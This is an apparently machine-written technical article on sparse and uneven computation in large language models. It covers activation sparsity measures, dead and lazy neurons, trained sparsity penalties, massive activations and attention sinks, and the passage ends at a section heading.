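# Sparse and uneven computation inside large language models

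## What a language model computes, and what it means to call that computation sparse

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of one. Nearly all current models are transformers, a design from 2017 that passes each token through a stack of layers. Training sets the numbers called weights, which the network then uses to compute other numbers, called activations, for each input.

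A language model ordinarily performs billions of operations for every token, using every part of its stack. The resulting activations are still uneven. On a given token, most neurons are at or near zero, and a few values are far larger than the rest. A small part of the network can often produce the top prediction on its own. Researchers call all of this "sparse", which is a problem because the word covers at least five claims, and a network can satisfy some of them but not others.

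### One token through the network

Meta's Llama models make a good template. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes their architecture and its strong influence on later open models such as Qwen and Mistral. Llama models are decoder-only transformers, which means that the computation at each position uses only that token and the ones before it.

A lookup table first turns the token into a vector h of d numbers (its embedding), with d in the thousands for a mid-sized model. This vector is the start of the residual stream, the running vector that the network keeps for each token. Each layer then contains two blocks, attention followed by feed-forward, and both kinds of block change the stream by the same rule:

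h ← h + F(norm(h))

Here F is what the block computes. Each block only adds to the stream, so the final vector is the embedding plus the sum of all block outputs. A very large number written early therefore stays there until a later block adds its negative. Researchers call such values massive activations when they are orders of magnitude larger than typical ones and occur in only a few channels (coordinates of the stream) and on only a few tokens.

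The norm in the formula is RMSNorm, which rescales a vector to a fixed length:

norm(h) = √d · h / ‖h‖

RMSNorm usually includes a trained scale for each channel. The normalization preserves the direction of h in a block's input but removes its length. One huge entry therefore shrinks the others. For example, RMSNorm turns (100, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) into roughly (2.83, 0.03, 0.03, …).

The attention block moves information between tokens. It consists of many attention heads, each with its own weight matrices that turn the normalised vector of every token into a query q, a key k and a value v. For the current token i and each token j up to and including i, the head computes a score sᵢⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ / √d_head, where d_head is the length of the query and key vectors. Softmax then converts the scores into attention weights:

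aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

The head's output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight, and a last matrix combines the outputs of all heads. Scores of 4, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. Before rounding, the weights sum to one and none is exactly zero, so a head always distributes one full unit of attention, even if no earlier token is relevant. Much of it often goes to an attention sink, a token (usually the first) that gets heavy attention regardless of its meaning.

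The feed-forward block, also called the MLP, works on each token separately. In its older form it is a sum over neurons:

F(x) = Σᵢ ReLU(kᵢ·x) vᵢ, with ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

Each MLP neuron compares the input with its own vector kᵢ. If the result is positive, the neuron adds that multiple of its output vector vᵢ to the stream, and otherwise it adds exactly nothing. Newer models mostly use a gated version called SwiGLU, which *Prox* (2026) describes as still the most widely adopted gated variant, with Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral as examples:

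F(x) = W_down (SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x), with SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. A SwiGLU neuron thus has two input vectors, a gate and an "up" vector, and its activation is the product of the two results. The difference from ReLU matters for sparsity because a SwiGLU neuron can be active even when z is negative. At z = −3, ReLU gives 0 but SiLU gives about −0.14, so if the up result is −4, the neuron's activation is about 0.57. The activation can be positive or negative, which is why some researchers interpret a neuron's positive and negative poles separately.

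After the last block, the network normalises the stream once more, multiplies it by a final matrix to get one score per vocabulary entry, and applies softmax to turn the scores into probabilities.

### Five claims under one name

People who call a language model sparse may mean any of these:

- Few neurons are active on a given token (activation sparsity).
- A few entries of an activation vector hold most of its total magnitude, whether or not the others are zero (concentration).
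- Many weights are removable, in the sense that the model works about as well with them set to zero.
- A small subgraph of the network is sufficient to reproduce its output.
- Few features are present at a time.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and researchers often treat it as a direction in activation space. In superposition, a network represents more features than the space has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. A polysemantic neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things.

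The five claims tend to hold together, but knowing that one holds seldom settles whether the others do. The clearest exception is that the first claim implies the second. If all but a few neurons are exactly zero, those few hold all of the magnitude, so the vector is also concentrated. The reverse does not follow, because one huge entry can dominate a vector that has no zeros.

A neuron that is nearly always off often can't be deleted, because the network may depend on it for the few tokens that activate it. In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2023) recorded the first feed-forward layer of T5, a Google text model with ReLU neurons, on about 410,000 tokens. Around 93.5% of the neurons were active on fewer than a tenth of the tokens, but every neuron was active at least once, and 99% were active on more than 1% of the tokens.

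A model can also have very sparse weights without having equally sparse activations. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small models on Python code while forcing most weights to zero. In the sparsest model, about 1 in 1,000 weights was nonzero, compared with 1 in 4 activations, and the training procedure imposed even that mild activation sparsity. Mixture-of-experts models are the reverse case. They route each token to a few of many feed-forward sub-networks, so only part of the model runs on any token, but Gao and colleagues class them as weight-dense because almost all their weights are nonzero. Gao and colleagues also found that raising weight sparsity in their models made the residual stream more concentrated, so the two properties can influence each other in practice, though they don't have to.

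The subgraph claim is the easiest to misread because its meaning depends on what counts as a part of the model. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) represent the model as a graph whose nodes are the successive states of each token's vector and whose edges are the operations between them. For a 100-token input and a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, this gives 6,302 nodes and 5,022,103 edges. They then look for a trace, a subgraph chosen to reproduce the full model's output distribution on one input. Each feed-forward block, with its thousands of neurons, is a single edge per token. These edges make up only about 3,000 of the five million, and nearly all the others are attention edges. A trace with 0.1% of the edges, about 5,000, could therefore in principle contain every feed-forward computation in the model.

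Nor does a small trace make the other weights disposable. The next input may need different ones, and Kervadec and colleagues keep static pruning, which removes the same parts for all inputs, apart from computation that varies with the input. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) adds a complication, namely that the same weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. (A circuit is a subgraph that accounts for the model's behaviour on one specific task, such as closing a quotation mark.)

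A set of edges can also be sufficient without being necessary. If a network has two routes to the same answer, either route is enough on its own, so neither is necessary. The two properties therefore need separate tests, and *Sparse or Dense?* (2026) ran both on OLMo2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. It tested sufficiency by keeping only the selected edges, and necessity by deleting those edges and keeping the rest.

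A single feature can make every coordinate of an activation vector nonzero. If the feature's direction has no special relation to the coordinates of a d-dimensional space, it contributes roughly 1/√d of its magnitude to each one, as *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) points out. Conversely, a single active neuron need not mean a single active feature, since a polysemantic neuron may be responding to one of its triggers or to several at once.

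### Three measures that disagree

Even with the claim settled, the number depends on the measure. Take an activation vector x with n entries. The simplest measure is the share of entries that are not zero. Another is the share of squared magnitude in the largest entry, max xᵢ² / Σ xᵢ². The participation ratio gives an effective number of large entries:

PR = (Σ xᵢ²)² / Σ xᵢ⁴

If k entries have equal size and the rest are zero, the ratio is exactly k, so it runs from 1 to n. Four vectors of length eight are enough to pull the measures apart:

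| Vector | Zero entries | Squared magnitude in largest entry | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 75% | 50% | 2 |
| (100, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | 0% | 99.9% | about 1 |
| (√7, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | 0% | 50% | 3.5 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | 0% | 12.5% | 8 |

The vector (1, 1, 0, …) is very sparse by the count of zeros, and (100, 1, 1, …) is fully dense, but the participation ratio ranks (100, 1, 1, …) as the sparser of the two. The vectors (√7, 1, 1, …) and (1, 1, 0, …) are equally sparse by the largest entry's share, although the first has its magnitude spread over considerably more entries.

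Two reasonable measures of sparsity can also give very different results in a trained network. Tubiana and Monasson (2016), in *Emergence of Compositional Representations in Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, trained a small two-layer network to generate handwritten digits. About 240 of its 400 hidden units were silent for a typical digit, which leaves 40% active. A participation ratio gave an estimate of about 20 strongly active units, or 5%, which is eight times lower. They cubed the activations in this ratio instead of squaring them as usual, because squaring would have let the many weakly active units bias the estimate. This was a tiny image model, so the figures don't carry over to other networks.

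Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, compared fifteen measures from signal processing. They object that counting zeros treats a tiny value the same as a large one, so a little noise ruins the measure. Counting the values below a threshold helps, but then the result depends on the threshold. They proposed six properties that a good measure should have, and only the Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality of wealth, had all six. The participation ratio, whose reciprocal is one of the fifteen, fails some of them. For example, adding zeros to a vector should make it sparser, but it doesn't change the ratio. The Gini index is 0.75 for the first vector in the table and 0.81 for the second.

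Exact zeros are rare in SwiGLU models, so counting active neurons requires a rule for which values to treat as zero. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, keep the entries with the largest absolute values until those values add up to a fraction p of the total, and count the rest as zero. With p = 0.9, a vector of one 100 and seven 1s is 87.5% sparse. *SGA-Sparse* (2026) distinguishes the gate activation, the up activation and their product, and the count can differ depending on which of these is measured.

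Work on very large values mostly reports kurtosis. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, by He, Noci and colleagues, defines kurtosis so that it equals d divided by the participation ratio, where d is the number of entries. It is 1 when all entries are equal and approaches d when one dominates. They compute it on each neuron's root-mean-square activation over many inputs, so their values describe a layer's average profile and can hide what happens on single tokens.

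Concentration also depends on the choice of coordinates. Elhage and colleagues argue that the residual stream should have no preferred coordinates, because one could rotate the whole stream, fold the opposite rotation into the weight matrices and get an identical function. A vector in a random direction has a kurtosis of about 3, or a participation ratio of about d/3. The streams they measured were far more concentrated, but a random rotation, which loses no information, reduced their kurtosis to almost exactly 3. MLP activations do have preferred coordinates, because ReLU and SiLU act on each neuron separately.

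The term "participation ratio" is used for two different measurements, one within a single token and one across many vectors. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) and *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025) both use the second. They apply the ratio to the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix, where it measures how many directions a set of vectors spreads over. If every token activated only one neuron, and all n neurons were activated equally often, the ratio within each token would be 1 and the ratio across the whole set would be close to n.

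### What each kind of study can answer

The most direct approach is to count how many neurons are active on a token under a stated rule, though this doesn't show whether the neurons counted as inactive matter. Tracing the largest values back to the blocks that produced them shows how concentration arises and which tokens it affects.

Researchers use ablation to test whether a trained network depends on a part. They remove the part, or replace its activation with something neutral such as its average, and see what changes. Because the network has had no chance to adapt, a collapse in performance shows only that this network relies on the part. To learn whether a model could have done without it, researchers change the design, train again, and check whether the pattern and the performance persist.

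Researchers use subgraph extraction to find how little of the network is enough to reproduce an output, given some definition of a part. Other studies compare different kinds of units to find which give the sparsest description. The main alternative to the neuron comes from the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Finally, researchers try to determine what individual units represent. They collect the inputs that activate a neuron, a pole or a direction, propose a description, and test whether it predicts the unit's activation on text that wasn't used to write the description.

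## Counting how many neurons are active

Active neurons are easiest to count in models with ReLU neurons, because an inactive neuron has a value of exactly zero and no threshold is needed. Li and colleagues first released the lazy neuron study, an early and broad survey of such models, in 2022. Others had already noticed sparse activations in transformers, but Li and colleagues measured how common they are and tried to explain why they arise.

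### The lazy neuron study

Before training, about half of the neurons in a ReLU layer are active on any token, because random weights produce positive and negative sums about equally often. Li and colleagues tracked this share while training T5-Base, which has 24 feed-forward layers of 3,072 neurons each. By the end of training it had fallen to an average of 2.7%, or about 83 neurons per layer, even though the training objective had no term favoring zeros. The share ranged from 1.1% in the sparsest layer to 12.0% in the densest.

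The result held for other transformers. In BERT, another text model, fewer than 10% of neurons were active, and in the image model ViT-B/16 the average was 6.3%. ViT normally uses a smoother function than ReLU. Li and colleagues replaced it with ReLU so that they could count active neurons, which lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. T5's figures were almost the same on held-out text as on training text. The pattern was weaker in ResNets, an older, non-transformer kind of image network, which had more than 10% of their neurons active in every layer.

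Larger models were sparser. In a 32-layer version of T5, many of the middle layers had under 1% of their neurons active, while no layer in the shallower versions was that sparse. Widening the layers raised the number of neurons active per token but lowered the percentage.

The set of active neurons changes from token to token, so an average of 3% does not mean that the other 97% are dead and could be deleted. In T5's first layer, every neuron was active at least once across 410,000 tokens. A few neurons were active on about half of the tokens, and the least active on about 0.001%, or roughly four tokens. The other layers looked similar.

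### Why training might turn neurons off

Li and colleagues suspected that the cause lies in gradient descent itself, the procedure that adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the error (the loss). Their argument concerns a network whose last two layers are a ReLU layer and a linear output layer:

f = Σⱼ ReLU(pⱼ) vⱼ

Here pⱼ is the input to neuron j and vⱼ is its output vector. Suppose the loss is half the squared distance between the output f and the target y. For a neuron i that is active, so that pᵢ > 0, the slope of the loss with respect to pᵢ is

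∂loss/∂pᵢ = vᵢ·(f − y) = pᵢ‖vᵢ‖² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(pⱼ) vᵢ·vⱼ − vᵢ·y

At the start of training, the output vectors are random with mean zero, uncorrelated with each other, and independent of the target. The second and third terms therefore average to zero over the random draw. Only the positive term pᵢ‖vᵢ‖² is left, so a step of gradient descent tends to lower pᵢ.

Intuitively, an active neuron in an untrained network adds a random vector to the output, and adding less of it usually brings the output closer to the target. Li and colleagues proved that the sign is the same for cross-entropy, the loss that language models use. Also, once pᵢ drops below zero on some input, ReLU's derivative is zero there, so training on that input no longer pushes pᵢ back up.

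The proof covers only the first training step. After that, the output vectors depend on the targets, and the averaging argument fails. The proof also doesn't establish how far activity should fall. In a transformer, moreover, most feed-forward layers are many blocks away from the output. Li and colleagues observed that the share of active neurons kept falling for a while and then stayed roughly level until the end of training.

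Li and colleagues tested the main alternative explanation, that sparsity reflects structure in the data. If so, a model that learns from unstructured data should have dense activations. They trained ViT on ImageNet-21k, a set of 14 million labelled images, with some or all of the labels randomized. With up to 70% random labels, the network became sparser. With 100%, the early layers became sparser and the later ones denser, but every layer still had fewer than 10% of its neurons active. Replacing the images with random pixels had a similar effect, and every layer again stayed below 10%.

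A third possible explanation for sparsity is that the network has more capacity than the data require. One test of this used an endless supply of random images with random labels, so that the network never saw an example twice and could not memorise anything. About 10–20% of the neurons in the middle layers were then active, considerably more than in the normal model but well below the 50% at initialisation.

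These results make it hard to attribute sparsity entirely to the data, though the data clearly affect the degree of sparsity. They support the gradient argument only by elimination, and all three experiments used an image model. Li and colleagues offered that argument as speculation.

### Dead neurons and detectors in OPT

In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) examined Meta's OPT models, which use ReLU and range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They counted a neuron as dead if it was never active on any token in a varied sample of more than 20 million. In some layers of the largest model, all in the first half of the network, over 70% of the neurons were dead. The second half had practically no dead neurons. Larger models had more dead neurons, and their remaining neurons were active less often.

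Sample size can't explain the difference from T5, because Voita and colleagues used about fifty times as much text, which gave each neuron more chances to activate. Some of their dead neurons may respond to patterns too rare to appear even in 20 million tokens, as they acknowledge. The two model families differ in architecture, training task and data, and neither group isolated the cause.

Small design choices can greatly affect sparsity. The 350-million-parameter OPT model had no dead neurons, and it is the only one in the family that normalises after each block instead of before. When Li and colleagues removed the skip connection around a single feed-forward block in T5-Large, that layer's sparsity changed substantially, and so did the way it developed during training.

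Many of the live neurons in OPT's early layers were token detectors. To qualify, a neuron had to be active at least 95% of the time when one of up to five tokens appeared, and those tokens had to account for at least 95% of its activity. The 66-billion-parameter model had 5,351 such neurons, a small minority of its total, since a single layer has over 35,000. Each detector usually covered variants of one word, such as "school", "School" and "schools". No layer had detectors for more than about 1,500 tokens, but successive layers covered mostly different ones, so together they covered over 10,000. Voita and colleagues found the same tendencies for sequences of two and three tokens.

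In over 80% of the detectors, the output vector points away from the tokens that trigger the neuron. For example, a detector for "weather" raises the scores of likely continuations such as "patterns" and "conditions" and lowers the score of "weather". These neurons therefore remove information about the current token from the residual stream.

Voita and colleagues explain the pattern by comparing the number of neurons in a layer with the number of things the layer has to represent. Early layers deal with words and short phrases, which are few enough that a large model can give some of them their own neurons and still have neurons left over. Later layers deal with meanings, which far outnumber the neurons. This explanation fits the data but remains a hypothesis.

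They also found neurons whose activity depends on where a token is in the text, largely regardless of what it is. They identified these with a measure of mutual information:

I = (1/T) Σₜ [ fₜ log(fₜ/f) + (1 − fₜ) log((1 − fₜ)/(1 − f)) ]

Here fₜ is how often the neuron is active at position t, f is how often it is active overall, and T is the number of positions, 2,048. The score is 0 for a neuron that is equally active at every position, and log 2, or about 0.69, for one that is always on at half of the positions and always off at the rest. Voita and colleagues counted neurons above 0.05 as positional. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten positional neurons switch on and off at regular intervals, each shifted slightly from the others, so that together they cover every position. Larger models have no neurons with this regular pattern and mark position more loosely. A model that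 Voita and colleagues trained without any explicit position signal still developed positional neurons.

### Models without exact zeros

SwiGLU neurons rarely produce an exact zero, because SiLU shrinks negative inputs, whereas ReLU sets them to zero. But the tendency towards low activity doesn't seem to depend on ReLU. When Li and colleagues trained BERT with GELU, a smooth function much like SiLU, the inputs to the neurons shifted towards negative values just as they did with ReLU.

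To measure how many activations one can set to zero before these models get noticeably worse, Szatkowski and colleagues define critical sparsity as the largest share of zeros at which a model keeps at least 99% of its original accuracy. They measured it on nine standard question-answering and text-completion tasks, using their rule of keeping the largest values up to a fraction p of the total, with the same p in every layer. The table shows a selection of their results.

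| Model | Neuron activations, base model | Neuron activations, instruction-tuned | Gate values, base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 50% | 50% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74% | 84% | 53% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44% | 45% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 62% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 47% | 44% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 71% | 60% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 72% | 69% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 66% | 69% | 40% |

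Larger models generally tolerate more zeros, though the Qwen models don't follow this trend closely. Szatkowski and colleagues also report that instruction tuning, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, consistently raises the tolerance. Their results support this for the larger Gemma and Llama models, but in four of the six Qwen2.5 models the tolerance for zeroed neuron activations fell.

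The averages hide large differences between tasks. LLaDA-8B has the architecture of Llama 3 8B but generates text by filling in a whole passage over several steps. Its critical sparsity was 51% on WinoGrande, a test of which noun a pronoun refers to, and 83% on PIQA, a test of physical common sense.

*Prox* reports that setting the smallest 70% of neuron activations in each layer to zero raised perplexity by less than 3% in most of the models it covers. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model assigns to the actual next token, so lower is better. In one layer of Qwen3-8B, the activations clustered sharply around zero with a few large values on either side, which helps explain why setting most of them to zero does little harm. The result is a best case, because finding the smallest activations requires computing all of them.

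The 70% that can be zeroed with little loss in performance and the 52% for Llama 3.1 8B are compatible, because a small rise in perplexity can accompany an accuracy loss of more than 1%. The two rules also spread the zeros differently across tokens and layers.

Both lines of work suggest that the gate alone is a poor guide to which neurons are active. A neuron's activation is its gate value times its up value, so a neuron with a gate value of 2 and an up value of 0.01 has an activation of 0.02, while one with a gate value of 0.2 and an up value of 3 has an activation of 0.6. Ranking the two by gate value would put the less active neuron first.

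Very large values can also distort the count. If a vector has 1,000 activations of 1, keeping 90% of the total means keeping 900 of them, so the vector is 10% sparse. If one activation of 10,000 is added, that entry alone exceeds 90% of the new total, so the same rule gives 99.9% sparsity even though the other values haven't changed. Szatkowski and colleagues suspect that something like this happened in the gates of Gemma 3 27B, where some layers measured as partly sparse even at p = 1, because the smallest values can be lost to rounding next to a huge one. They did not test this explanation.

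### Sparsity that training asks for

T5 and OPT developed low activity even though their training didn't reward it. Their designers chose ReLU, which makes zeros possible, but did nothing to make them common. SwiGLU models also develop many near-zero values without being trained to, although the researchers produced the exact zeros in the experiments above. Training can reduce activity much further if the objective rewards sparsity.

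Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, trained models of 0.5 to 2 billion parameters with the gated design of Llama and Qwen and made two changes. They replaced SiLU with ReLU in the gate, and they added a penalty to the loss:

λ · (average of |h| over all layers, tokens and neurons)

Here h is a neuron's activation and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty's slope is the same for all active neurons, so it pushes small activations toward zero as strongly as large ones. A neuron stays active on a token only if its activity lowers the prediction error enough to outweigh the penalty. The paper measures what each change contributes using 1.5-billion-parameter models.

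| Gate function | Penalty λ | Active neurons per layer, of 5,632 | Cross-entropy | Mean accuracy on seven tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU | 0 | 5,632 | 2.240 | 47.1% |
| ReLU | 0 | 911 | 2.255 | 46.4% |
| ReLU | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 29 | 2.297 | 46.2% |

With ReLU alone, without the penalty, 16% of the neurons were active. That is several times the 2.7% in T5-Base, so ReLU transformers have no single natural level of sparsity. Cetin and colleagues describe the model as having "more than 20% sparsity", a considerable understatement, since about 84% of its activations are zero. Adding the penalty reduced the number of active neurons from 911 to 29, or 0.5%.

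They call the effect on performance negligible, and for task accuracy it is. But cross-entropy rises from 2.255 to 2.297, which means about 4% higher perplexity, or about 6% higher than the SiLU model's. That increase seems small but real for 99.5% zeros. A slightly stronger penalty was clearly worse. They report essentially no drop in task performance up to λ = 3 × 10⁻⁵, but their detailed results at that value show an accuracy of 44.8%. These results don't show that the method would work as well in much larger models trained for far longer.

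Part of the sparsity came from dead neurons, which had stopped activating. With λ = 2 × 10⁻⁵, more than 30% of the neurons were inactive for an entire training step of about a million tokens. When Cetin and colleagues repeatedly moved the gate weights of dead neurons back towards random values, almost none stayed dead, the average remained at 29 active neurons, and accuracy rose slightly to 46.6%. Activity settled at its low level early, after about 1,000 of the 30,000 training steps.

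Li and colleagues had earlier enforced sparsity during training with a hard cap, keeping only the k largest activations in each layer and setting the rest to zero. A T5 model with 3 billion parameters and 16,384 neurons per layer lost only about 0.3% in accuracy with k = 128. In ViT, a cap of 128 left accuracy on clean images unchanged at about 75% and made the model more robust. With 80% of the training labels randomised, ViT scored 30.8% with the cap, compared with 25.4% without it.

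A penalty lets the number of active neurons vary between tokens, whereas a cap allows every token the same number. In the penalised model of Cetin and colleagues, the token with the most active neurons in a layer often had more than ten times the average. Even at the strongest penalty, where the average was below one active neuron per layer, a small fraction of tokens activated several hundred.

Activity also varied with depth. The first two layers were the least active, and activity rose to a peak around layer 6 of 28. Without the penalty, it peaked around layer 13. OPT's early layers were also sparse, but in T5 and ViT the first and last few layers were denser than the middle ones. How activity varies with depth therefore seems to depend on the type of model.

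Among common tokens, those that activated the fewest neurons were fragments of web addresses, such as "doi" and "gov", and beginnings of contractions, such as "doesn", all of which have a predictable continuation. Words like "Vermont", "Greeks" and "formaldehyde" activated the most. The number of active neurons was far higher for the very first tokens of a text and then fell steeply.

Cetin and colleagues interpret this as the model doing more computation when a token carries a lot of information or has little context before it. That is plausible for words like "formaldehyde". For the first tokens, the cause may instead be a special role of the opening position, unrelated to missing context. In OPT, Voita and colleagues had to exclude the marker that opens each text from their search for token detectors, because it alone accounted for most of the activity of many neurons. We can't tell from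 counts of active neurons which explanation is right.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models are sparse by design. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a router selects 8 of 128 experts for each token in each layer, so 6.25% of the experts run. The developers chose this figure, unlike the 2.7% in T5. It doesn't measure how evenly the model uses its experts, because a router that always chose the same 8 would produce the same figure as one that spread its choices over all 128.

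Experts differ in how sparse they are internally. Each is a small feed-forward block with its own neurons, and Szatkowski and colleagues measured critical sparsity separately for every expert in this model. The average changed little from layer to layer, but some experts tolerated far more zeros than the others in their layer. Sparsity within experts compounds the sparsity from selecting only some experts for each token. If half of the activations in each selected expert are expendable, only about 3% of the layer's neurons are needed for a given token.

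### Active neurons that don't matter, and small activations that do

A neuron adds its activation times its output vector to the residual stream, but a count of active neurons depends only on the activations. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 5 and an output vector of length 0.1, and another has an activation of 0.2 and an output vector of length 10. The first adds a vector of length 0.5 and the second a vector of length 2, but a rule that removes the smallest activations would discard the second neuron first. *Prox* treats the size of the activation as a natural measure of contribution, which is reasonable only if the output vectors have similar lengths.

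A large contribution may have no effect, because another strongly active neuron with the opposite output vector can cancel it, or because later layers may not use the direction in which the neuron writes. Small contributions can also add up. A thousand activations of 0.01 have the same effect as a single activation of 10 if their output vectors are identical.

The experiments on SwiGLU models suggest that this last case is uncommon, since removing more than half of the activations at once usually does little harm. But they measure averages over many tokens and tasks, which would barely change if a rarely active neuron were removed, even one that the network depends on. Detecting such a dependence requires removing the neuron and measuring the effect on the tokens where it was active.

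## Where very large values and attention concentrate

The first token of a text activates an unusual number of neurons. In the middle layers of most language models, it also has a few residual stream values that are thousands of times larger than the rest, and many attention heads give it most of their attention. The large values and the concentrated attention usually occur on the same tokens, and researchers have traced in some detail how the values can produce the attention pattern.

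### Massive activations

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) examined 25 language models and named the very large values "massive activations". They count a value in the residual stream as massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude at the same layer. The table gives the four largest magnitudes at one layer in each of three models.

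| Model | Four largest magnitudes | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2,622; 1,547; 802; 477 | 0.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1,264; 781; 51; 51 | 0.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100; 5,296; 1,015; 468 | 0.3 |

Massive activations are rare. A short sentence produces about 40,000 activations per layer in Llama 2 7B, and at most four of them are massive. In Llama 2 13B, only the two largest qualify. The largest activations in Llama 2 70B exceed 15,000.

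Massive activations always occur in the same channels of a given model, whatever the input. In Llama 2 7B these are channels 1415 and 2533 out of 4,096, and in Llama 2 13B they are 2100 and 4743. Mixtral-8x7B has them in channels 2070 and 3398. Mistral-7B also has them in channel 2070, which led Mingjie Sun and colleagues to suspect that Mixtral's developers started from Mistral's weights.

The affected tokens vary more between models. Llama 2 13B, MPT and GPT-2 have massive activations only on the first token. Llama 2 7B has them on the first token and on the first period or newline. Others, including Llama 2 70B, Mistral-7B and Phi-2, also have them on other delimiters and on some words that carry little meaning, such as "and" and "of". Instruction tuning mostly leaves the positions and sizes unchanged, although in Mixtral the newline token loses its massive activations.

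The values are nearly constant. Over 100 sequences of 4,096 tokens, the two largest in Llama 2 7B averaged 2,557 and −1,507, with standard deviations of 141 and 83. Both deviations are 5.5% of the mean, as expected if the two channels rise and fall together. The ratios in magnitude also support this, at 1.70 between the two averages and, in the table, 1.69 between the first and second values and 1.68 between the third and fourth. Since the four values come from two tokens, both tokens probably carry the same pattern at different strengths.

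In Llama 2 7B, massive activations appear abruptly in layer 2 and then hardly change until layer 30 of 32. Most other models have the same sudden rise, long plateau and fall near the end. Some image transformers also have massive activations, but they start later in the network and occur at patches that differ from image to image.

### Outlier dimensions

Researchers had known for some years that a few channels can hold unusually large values. In 2021, Timkey and van Schijndel reported values of up to 3,000 in a few channels of GPT-2's second-to-last layer. These channels dominated standard measures of vector similarity, so a comparison of two words could depend almost entirely on a few numbers. The same year, Kovaleva and colleagues described outlier weights in GPT-2's normalization layers. Zhao and colleagues later found such a weight in Llama 2 13B, in channel 2100, one of the model's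 two massive channels.

Much of the interest was practical, because engineers often store activations with few bits to save memory, and one large value makes this difficult. Suppose a program stores a vector as whole numbers from −127 to 127, scaled so that the largest value fits. If the largest value is 2,622, one step is about 20.6, and every value between about −10 and 10 rounds to zero, which in Llama 2 7B would be almost the whole vector.

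In 2022, Dettmers and colleagues identified outlier features, which are channels with large values on many tokens. A massive activation, by contrast, is a single value in one channel on one token. The threshold for an outlier feature, a magnitude of 6, is also far lower than for a massive activation. Mingjie Sun and colleagues applied the 2022 definition and found 10 outlier features in Llama 2 7B and 25 in Llama 2 13B. None of these channels contained massive activations, so the two phenomena are distinct, though both make models harder to compress.

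Starting in 2019, several groups noticed that attention heads in BERT often focus on the separator token, which marks the end of a text segment and has no meaning of its own.

### The discovery of attention sinks

When a language model generates text, it stores the key and value vectors of all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, so the store grows with every token. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, wanted to run models on endless text with limited memory. Keeping only the most recent tokens fails as soon as the first token is dropped. Llama 2 13B had a perplexity of 5,158 with only the latest 1,024 tokens of a book in memory, compared with 5.40 when it kept the book's first four tokens and the latest 1,020.

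The model needed tokens at the start of the sequence, but their content hardly mattered. When Xiao and colleagues replaced the first four with newlines, perplexity was still only 5.60. They called these initial tokens attention sinks. In Llama 2 7B, the first two layers attend mostly to recent tokens, and all later layers attend heavily to the first token.

The severity of the failure and the number of initial tokens needed to repair it varied greatly between models. This table gives perplexity at a fixed memory size of 4,096 tokens for Llama 2 7B and 2,048 for the others.

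| Model | No initial tokens kept | One | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3,360 | 11.88 | 10.51 | 9.59 |
| MPT-7B | 460 | 14.99 | 15.00 | 14.99 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 | 12.09 |
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 |

In this test, only Llama 2 7B spread the attention sink over several initial tokens. The other three models recovered fully with a single token, although Xiao and colleagues concluded that models generally spread the sink over several.

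Softmax explains why dropping the sink does so much damage. In the earlier example of a head with scores of 4, 1 and 0, suppose the token with the score of 4 is the sink. Without it, the weights of the other two tokens rise from 0.05 and 0.02 to 0.73 and 0.27. Both weights grow almost sixteenfold, although neither token has become more relevant. If this happens in many heads at once, later layers receive inputs very different from those in training.

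Xiao and colleagues also used softmax to explain why attention sinks exist. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so any weight that doesn't go to relevant tokens has to go to others. The first token is convenient for this because all later tokens can attend to it.

A few months later, Mingjie Sun and colleagues linked concentrated attention to massive activations. They found that in Llama 2 7B, attention becomes concentrated in layer 3, directly after the massive activations appear, on every token that carries them, including the first token and the first period or newline. In the middle layers, attention scores before softmax were mostly negative for ordinary tokens and slightly positive for tokens with massive activations. This difference is enough for softmax to give the latter most of the weight.

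### An early block writes the values and a late block cancels them

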